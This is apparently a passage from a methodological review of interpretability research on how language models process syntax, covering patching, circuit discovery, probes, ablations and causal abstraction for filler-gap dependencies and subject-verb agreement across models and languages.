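Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, show that shared words are a serious concern. They used distributed alignment search to learn directions in Pythia 1B, then tested them on entirely new vocabulary in a new template. The directions generalised poorly, while ordinary activation patching identified much the same components in the original and new sets. The comparison is uneven because patching has no training examples to overfit. Even so, the poor generalisation means that transfer to a new construction is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when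 the words are familiar than when they are new.

To control for shared positions, Kumon and Yanaka used the prompts *Paris is the capital of* and *Rome is the capital of*. These prompts require the model to carry information over a similar distance to filler-gap sentences, but patching produced a clearly different pattern. The filler-gap components therefore do more than copy information from a few words earlier.

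To test the end-of-sentence explanation, Boguraev and colleagues compared sentences like *Last night some man ran*, which can end at the verb, with ones like *Yesterday that boy liked*, which need an object. The filler-gap directions had significantly less effect on these sentences than on real filler-gap sentences. This control is informative only at the verb, because no earlier word predicts whether the sentence can end. The smaller effect does not rule out some contribution from an end-of-sentence signal.

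The other control was subject-verb agreement, as in *The boy that the man liked is* and *The boys that the man liked are*. Both sentences contain a filler and a gap, so swapping a pure filler-gap signal between them would change nothing, and neither would swapping a pure end-of-sentence signal. This control can therefore show that a direction doesn't carry grammatical number, but it can't distinguish those two signals.

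The last explanation has mathematical support. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. With such mappings, their interventions on language models with random weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the GPT-2 name task. Swapping one direction is far more restrictive, and testing it on a left-out construction adds a check, because the direction was not trained on that construction.

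In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) add a control for the training procedure. For every direction, they learn a second one from the same sentence pairs with the correct next words swapped, then subtract its effect from that of the first. If training could link any difference between two sentences to either next word, both directions would work equally well and the subtraction would give zero.

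### Shared heads and shared signals

Even if a direction transfers, the model may use different components to produce it in each construction. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched attention heads one at a time. In Pythia 1B, heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 mattered at the last word in all seven filler-gap constructions. They also mattered in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Although questions after *know* and the much rarer pseudo-clefts ended up relying on the same heads, the effects for the questions were close to their final size by training step 4,000, while those for the pseudo-clefts were still growing after step 10,000.

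Each patch swapped activations between two sentences of the same construction, so the heads could still carry a different signal in each construction. To test this, a researcher could patch a head's output from *I know who the man liked* into *It was clear that the man liked*. If the model then predicts a full stop after the second sentence, the signal is also interchangeable between the constructions.

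Kumon and Yanaka also used the method to study *any* and *ever*, which need a context such as negation or a question. The important heads and layers varied across the eight constructions they tested. After *No student*, for example, the information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other constructions.

The three filler-gap heads, however, may also serve other relations. Amplifying their outputs by up to 50 percent improved accuracy on most of the filler-gap sets in BLiMP where there was room for improvement. It also improved subject-verb agreement, but only when an attractor came between the subject and the verb. In a separate study of the same model, Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that the head carrying most of the subject's number was in layer 13. The three filler-gap heads come earlier, so they might help that head find the subject. Researchers who claim that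 all filler-gap constructions share a mechanism should therefore also test other long-distance relations, to show how far the sharing extends.

Different kinds of agreement may also share components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1 percent of units in seven models that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement (*these keys*) and agreement with words like *themselves* shared 15 to 23 percent of their selected units, compared with 6 to 8 percent for agreement and other phenomena. As a control, they split grammatical sentences into fake "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" groups. The units selected from two halves of these data overlapped by about 1 percent.

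But they recorded the units at the end of each sentence, after any error had occurred. Some of these units may respond to agreement errors without helping the model predict the correct form. Ablating the units found for one kind of agreement and measuring next-word predictions for another would test whether the shared units affect prediction.

### When the dependency is only partly allowed

People readily accept *I know what she looked down and saw*, but *I know what she hates art and loves* sounds wrong. Linguists use the term "island" for a phrase that blocks the link between a filler and its gap. If islands block the usual filler-gap mechanism, an intervention learned on ordinary questions should work better on the first sentence than on the second.

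Boguraev and Mahowald tested this on 33 phrases, repeating the search five times in each of three small models. The interventions worked better on phrases after which the model gave a gap higher probability. They conclude that the models process all these sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, which some phrases partly block.

Their measure of how readily a model expects a gap is the same quantity as D. It compares how much a filler changes the surprisal of an object with how much it changes the surprisal of a full stop, so a tendency to end the sentence regardless of the filler cancels out. But D is also the shift that a complete swap would produce, so an intervention that transferred the same fraction of every difference would have a larger effect wherever D was larger. The correlation is therefore partly built in. The fraction transferred would be more informative. If it stayed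 roughly constant across the 33 phrases, one mechanism could explain them all, but if it fell in the islands, the model's remaining expectation of a gap there would probably have another source.

### From one language to another

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 15 languages. They learned a direction in one language and tested it in others, using four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied number agreement in 12 languages, the choice between *he* and *she* in 13, and filler-gap dependencies in 7.

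One control kept the sentences but measured the effect on irrelevant words. After *The man* or *The men*, for example, a number direction should change the odds of *is* versus *are*, but not of *dog* versus *give*. The other control applied each direction to a different grammatical relation. For all three relations, transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control.

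The researchers also tested grammatical next words that they had not used in training, such as *has* and *have*. Transfer for number agreement was still significantly better than the controls, but transfer for filler-gap dependencies was usually not significantly better than the control with irrelevant words. The evidence that languages share a mechanism is therefore stronger for number agreement.

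Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Each additional standard deviation of grammatical distance reduced the shift by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the relation and the position. The regression had no random slopes, so the p-values for these effects may be too small.

Boguraev and colleagues argue that this gradient is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the interventions rely on matching translations of the same words. But in their data, languages with similar grammar also share more related words and more tokens, so we would expect a similar gradient even if the interventions did rely on translations. Training the interventions on some nouns and testing them on translations of different nouns would be a better control.

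Languages that transferred more to others also tended to receive more, whereas the English constructions divided into sources and recipients. These languages were usually grammatically typical of the sample. The amount of training text was a poor predictor of transfer for number agreement and filler-gaps, though not for pronouns. These correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages. All 12 languages in the number-agreement test are Indo-European, so a language that is typical here might not be typical of a more varied sample.

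### Agreement heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* compares the locations of agreement heads in 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, four whose verbs don't (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English. In six models, the researchers patched every head between prompts with different pronouns and mapped the effects for each language. They correlated the maps for each pair of languages within each model.

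They measured the effect of a patch in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery is the fraction the patch restores of the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. Target-logit recovery is how much the patch raises the logit of the right form alone, so this measure also works when both pronouns take the same verb form.

With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between languages with changing verbs was 0.59, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns the researchers compared and the direction of the patch. Target-logit recovery gave lower and more variable correlations, but they were still higher between two languages with changing verbs than between one such language and one without.

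English verbs change only in the third person singular, as in *speaks*. When the comparison involved this form, the English maps in all six models were more similar to those of languages with changing verbs. The researchers conclude that sharing depends on whether a sentence requires the grammatical operation, not on the language as a whole.

Measurement noise could produce part of this pattern. In Swedish, *talar* is correct after every pronoun, so patching has little to restore and the map may be mostly noise. Suppose the maps from two halves of the Spanish prompts correlate at 0.9, and those from two halves of the Swedish prompts at 0.3. Even if both languages used exactly the same heads, their maps would correlate at only about √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52. The same problem could make English look less similar when its verb doesn't change. Correlating the maps from two halves of the prompts within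 each language would show how much of the difference is noise.

The prompts also limit the conclusion because they name the task and the verb and put the pronoun last, as in *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he*. If the verb form is a single token, the model predicts it at the pronoun, so no head needs to carry the pronoun's person or number to another position. A model could also have learned this format from grammar tables. The heads found with these prompts may therefore differ from those that connect *keys* to *are* in *The keys to the cabinet are*.

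The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and required at least 50 for each language in each model. This requirement and a filter on how the tokeniser split the verbs reduced the original 34 languages to 29. If a model relied on different heads in languages where it often chose the wrong form, this selection would have removed much of the evidence. The data therefore support only the claim that models use similarly located heads when they successfully conjugate a verb on request. Repeating the patches in ordinary sentences with attractors, and including the model's errors, would test whether the same heads handle agreement more generally.

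## What to conclude when behaviour and internal evidence disagree

A classifier may recover the subject's number from a model's activations in every sentence, while the model often predicts the wrong verb form. Or the model may still predict the right form after a researcher ablates the attention head that is supposed to carry the number. Often both measurements are correct, and the mistake is to assume that one implies the other.

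### The information is present but the behaviour fails

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, tested base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen in three ways on the same minimal pairs. They trained a classifier to tell good sentences from bad ones using the activations at the last token, compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and asked the model which sentence was better. On syntax, the classifier scored 97 percent, the prompted answers scored 56.1 percent, and the probability comparison fell in between. The chat versions gave better prompted answers about grammar than the base versions, but the classifier scored about the same on both. He, Nie and colleagues conclude that models have more competence than their performance shows, and that even direct probabilities may underestimate it.

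The classifier's results do not justify this conclusion. The classifier learns from labelled examples and uses activations from after the error, so it may only detect that something unexpected came earlier. To correct for shortcuts, the researchers trained the same classifier on a random vector for each sentence. But random vectors carry no information about the words, so this baseline cannot show whether particular words give away the answer. In the earlier *Decoding Probing* study, the same kind of classifier did well on many of BLiMP's sets using only averaged word vectors.

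If probes measured the knowledge behind a model's behaviour, models with better probe scores should also be more accurate on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 models with probes that reconstruct the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. The scores of one standard probe explained about 5 percent of the variation in overall BLiMP accuracy, which was not significant, and less than 1 percent of the variation in subject-verb agreement. The study also checked, on four hard sets, whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60 percent of sentences for most models. A probe that finds the link half the time would match the model in 50 percent of sentences if their results were unrelated, whatever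 the model's accuracy.

This is good evidence against using probe scores as a substitute for behavioural tests, but weaker evidence about whether models use syntax. Many of the 32 models belong to the same families, and the models' overall BLiMP scores were close together, so a real correlation would have been hard to detect. Also, 21 of the models process text from left to right. These models compute the vector at the verb only after the verb is in the input, so a link that the probe finds there cannot have influenced the verb's own probability.

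In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. A probe tests only the first condition. If attention head H represents the subject's number, patching its output should change the verb, and in some sentences H should carry the wrong number and cause the wrong verb.

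Suppose that the log-odds of a singular verb are L = S + 2A + 0.5, where S and A are +1 if the subject and attractor, respectively, are singular and −1 if they are plural, and H supplies the term S. A probe on H would identify the subject's number perfectly, but the model would follow the attractor and get both conditions wrong where the two nouns differ in number. Ablating H would leave accuracy at 50 percent, so accuracy would not reveal H's effect. Tripling H's output, however, would change L to 3S + 2A + 0.5, which gives the correct verb in all four conditions. The researcher could then conclude that the model uses the subject's number but gives the attractor more weight. If tripling H's output had not changed L, the probe would have found information that the model does not use at that point.

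### The behaviour succeeds but the circuit explains little

The labelled circuit that Marks and colleagues found for agreement had a faithfulness of only 0.21, although the full model was usually right. A score this low may mean that the circuit is incomplete or that the account of the mechanism is wrong. It may also reflect how the researcher ablated the rest of the model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show how much the type of ablation affects the circuit found. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on GPT-2's name task with the same threshold under two kinds of ablation. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave circuits with 353 connections on average and an accuracy of 91 percent, while setting activations to zero gave circuits with 2,195 connections and an accuracy of 88 percent. Activations from another prompt still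 contain much of what the two prompts share, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

The next step is to add components to the circuit gradually and plot its faithfulness under both kinds of ablation. If a few more components bring faithfulness close to 1 in every condition, the first circuit was merely incomplete. If it takes thousands, the computation may be spread widely, or heads and neurons may be the wrong units for describing it. Until then, the researcher can say that the named components contribute, but not that the model lacks some other mechanism.

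Bayat Makou and colleagues claim that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, citing two papers from 2024. Li and Subramani found circuits that passed necessity tests but were either inconsistent or unspecific. They ask whether a circuit should be defined as a "fuzzy" set of components that varies from input to input. This definition would fit their data better, but a claim about a fuzzy circuit is harder to refute unless researchers say in advance which components should matter for which sentences.

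### The ablation changes nothing

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit for the name task with only three connections. They run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The researchers then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
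| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Anyone who removed one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The three connections form a chain, so removing one breaks it, and removing another should make no further difference to it. Whatever kept the model working after the first removal must therefore have also depended on the two remaining connections, rather than being a separate backup route. For example, after losing its direct connection to the output, the head could still act through later layers until the researchers also cut off its input.

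An ablation can have no effect for at least three reasons. The component may be irrelevant. A backup may take over only after the ablation, as some heads do in GPT-2's name circuit. Or a parallel route may have been active all along. Suppose that ablating head H leaves an agreement gap of 3 unchanged, but ablating both H and another head, K, reduces it to 0. If K is a backup, it adds nothing while H is intact and 3 units once H is ablated. If K is a parallel route, each head supplies 3 units whenever it is intact, but a later neuron saturates and passes on only 3 of the 6.

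To tell whether K is a backup for H or a parallel route, the researcher can ablate H while holding K's output at its value in the intact model. If K is a backup, the gap falls to 0, because H normally produces it and K can no longer compensate for the loss of H. The gap stays at 3 if K is a parallel route, because either head is enough to produce it. If no such combination of interventions reveals an effect, the researcher has no evidence that H matters, though an untested third route could still be masking its effect.

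### Two circuits fit equally well

Suppose that a network only has to report whether two nouns differ in number. It could compute either of two pairs of intermediate results:

| Nouns | At least one plural | Both plural | Only first plural | Only second plural | Nouns differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key, cabinet | no | no | no | no | no |
| key, cabinets | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| keys, cabinet | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
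| keys, cabinets | yes | yes | no | no | no |

One circuit outputs "yes" when at least one noun is plural but not both. The other outputs "yes" when only the first noun is plural or only the second is. Their outputs are always the same, so no input can distinguish them.

A patch can distinguish a network that computes "both plural" from one that computes "only second plural", if the researcher knows where each network holds that intermediate result. Suppose the researcher runs each network on *keys, cabinet* but replaces the intermediate result with its value from *keys, cabinets*. In the first network, the result changes to "yes" and the final answer becomes "no". In the second, nothing changes, because the result is "no" for both inputs.

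It is hard to tell what a neuron represents, because the interpretation can depend on the cutoff a researcher chooses. If a neuron's activation equals the number of plural nouns in a two-noun sentence, it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who sets the cutoff at 0.5 will conclude that the neuron represents "at least one plural", while one who sets it at 1.5 will conclude that it represents "both plural".

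Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the function in the table, and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that performed perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them, and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

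Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several functions at once had fewer. The counts are so high partly because XOR has only four basic inputs, which rule out very few explanations. Language has far more inputs, so the problem could be less severe, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone has to show this.

Chen and colleagues looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the name task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each scored 100 percent with everything else set to zero. For agreement between determiners and nouns, as in *these keys*, two circuits that also overlapped little scored 100 and 96 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms, all active in the normal model.

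The experiment shows that a search can return very different circuits for the same task. It is weaker evidence that the model normally runs several independent mechanisms. The two name circuits share 96 connections, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46 percent. Either the shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. Running the second circuit alone without the shared connections would show whether it is independent of the first. Running the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 would show how far the search itself can assemble a working circuit.

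### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The problem gets worse if researchers can choose freely how to map a model's activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, assuming, among other things, that the network solves the task and that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate results itself, and write in whatever activation produces the algorithm's answer. A perfect match may therefore reflect the map's computation more than the model's. In their experiments, flexible maps even matched an algorithm to small Pythia models that cannot do the name task.

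One reply is to restrict the maps. In the same experiments, the most flexible maps gave a nearly perfect match even before training, while linear maps approached one only in the fully trained model. The linear match roughly tracked the model's performance on the task. Sun and Toneva also limit how much their linear maps can amplify a signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a model and an algorithm respond alike to interventions, this may not show where the model represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns every variable its own separate block of the model.

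Using only linear maps assumes that the model represents the relevant features linearly, and Sutter and colleagues recommend them only where there is reason to think it does. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that represent features nonlinearly, though they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way. The failure of a linear map is therefore evidence against a linear representation of the algorithm's variables, and only indirectly against the algorithm.

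The other reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps for the name task failed on test sentences with names that were not in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even that a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of faces show the same relation by comparing relations, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows.

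This reply seems more useful for work on sentences because it doesn't require us to know in advance how a model encodes number. A researcher can fit the map on some nouns and templates and test it on others. The test sentences should include conditions where rival algorithms predict different verbs, since testing new nouns in the old template would not reveal that a map tracks the first noun.

### The circuit holds on average but fails in one condition

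The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b worked on nearly every type of sentence but lost half its sufficiency when *often* came before the verb. An average over all the test sentences would have hidden this. When a circuit fails in one condition, the model may use a different mechanism there, the circuit may have relied on a shortcut in the others, or the researcher may have pooled two tasks that need different mechanisms.

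These explanations are hard to separate in a study by Chen and colleagues. The 11 connections common to 20 of their circuits for the name task scored over 90 percent on their own, and a three-connection circuit scored 86.7 percent. Those three connections looked essential, because removing them from the circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80 percent. But when the researchers split the task into its two templates and searched each one separately, they found working circuits without the three connections. They conclude that the connections looked essential only because the earlier searches had pooled the templates.

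Another explanation is that each template alone is an easier task. In one, such as *After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob handed a drink to*, the answer is always the first name. In the other, where Ann hands over the drink, it is always the second. A circuit for one template can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without identifying the giver and the receiver. Only mixing the templates rules out this shortcut, just as mixing *key* and *keys* rules out a bias towards singular verbs.

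Researchers can test the circuit found on each template by running it on the other template. A circuit that copies the first name will choose the wrong name nearly every time, while one that identifies the recipient should still work. In general, researchers should search for a circuit in each condition and test it in all the others. If a circuit fails in any condition, the claim should cover only the conditions where it passed, even if the average across conditions is high.

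### Verdicts

| Disagreement | Possible causes | Next experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number is decodable but the verb is wrong | The probe uses a shortcut, the model ignores the information, or another signal outweighs it | Strengthen the number signal in the sentences that the model gets wrong | If the log-odds shift, the model uses the information but not strongly enough. If not, the information is only present |
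| The verb is right but the circuit explains little | Missing components, a harsh ablation or a wrong account | Enlarge the circuit under two kinds of ablation | The components contribute. Claims about what the model lacks must wait for a nearly complete circuit |
| Ablation changes nothing | An irrelevant component, a backup or a parallel route | Ablate the component with other candidates held fixed, then ablate them together | An effect with the others fixed means a backup. An effect only when ablated together means either route is enough |
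| Two circuits fit equally well | One algorithm in different places, two algorithms, or too free a search | Patch a step where they predict different outputs, using new words | Reject a circuit that fails. If both pass, claim only what they have in common |
| The circuit fails in one condition | Another route, a shortcut or pooled tasks | Try each condition's circuit in the others | Limit the claim to the conditions that the circuit passes |

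### When the evidence answers different questions

Some apparent disagreements need no further experiment because the claims explain the model at different levels and do not conflict. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For subject-verb agreement, the computational explanation might be that the model chooses a verb that matches the subject, the algorithmic explanation that it copies the subject's grammatical number to the last word, and the implementational explanation that attention head 7 in layer 13 does the copying.

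Behaviour bears most directly on the computational level, and patching on the algorithmic and implementational levels. Pythia-1b kept choosing mostly correct verbs while the attention head that mattered most changed, which is a change of implementation and perhaps nothing more. Similarly, two circuits with different connections may both copy the subject's number. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different accounts of the computation. Their definition also treats placing the same algorithm in two different parts of the network as a conflict, though it usually isn't one for a psycholinguist who only wants to know which noun controls the verb.

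The levels are not independent, however. An algorithm that uses only the subject's number predicts that attractors have no effect, so attraction errors refute it as a complete account, even if the patching results support it. The model may still implement the simple algorithm imperfectly. Geiger and colleagues discuss this possibility and note that a less accurate algorithm may explain more if it is simpler or if the system treats departures from it as errors. Adding an attractor term would predict the model's verbs better, but the resulting algorithm would no longer count *The key to the cabinets are* as a mistake. The simple algorithm may better summarise what the model has learned, but someone studying attraction needs the attractor term.

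### How much evidence a causal claim needs

In two position papers from 2026, researchers ask authors to say more about what their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues ask them to match each claim to one of three kinds of question, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim would be that H's output predicts the subject's number. An interventional claim would be that changing H changes the verb on average across a set of sentences. A counterfactual claim would be that the model would have chosen *are* in a particular sentence if H had been different.

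Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching results do not establish the counterfactual they think a claim of necessity requires. This seems too pessimistic for a single language model, because a researcher can rerun the same sentence with H ablated. But they are right that the answer depends on what else stays fixed. For example, ablating H may change the verb only when a backup head is held fixed so that it cannot respond.

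Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, a practice they take from economics, where authors usually state the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. They also want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and test at least one of the assumptions. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that high faithfulness shows that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, but not that the model uses this circuit rather than another. As an example of an assumption that later failed, they cite the idea that the features in a sparse autoencoder are a unique set of basic units. A 2025 study found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

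On the pragmatic view, this asks for too much. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) hold that researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge their methods by results on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar reply in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics had shown that such patches can work through dormant pathways, and defenders replied in part that the method still predicts and controls behaviour, whether or not the pathway is the usual one.

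The pragmatic standard is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's agreement errors. An intervention that does so on new sentences, without other damage, is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But its success does not show that H carries the subject's number, because raising the logits of plural verbs just before the output would also change the verb. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task is informative about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would fail in those cases. Practical users therefore need controlled sentences too. An intervention that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun will work when that noun and the subject have the same number, but it will fail after *The key to the cabinets*, where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural.

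Disclosure can be brief. For head H, authors could state that their claim is causal and based on patches between sentences that differ only in the subject's number. They would list their assumptions that no dormant route carries the effect and that the agreement gap is the right measure. They could test the first assumption by repeating the patch with the other heads held fixed. If the effect then disappeared, they would claim only that H influences the verb through other heads, and would have to find out whether those heads normally carry the subject's number.
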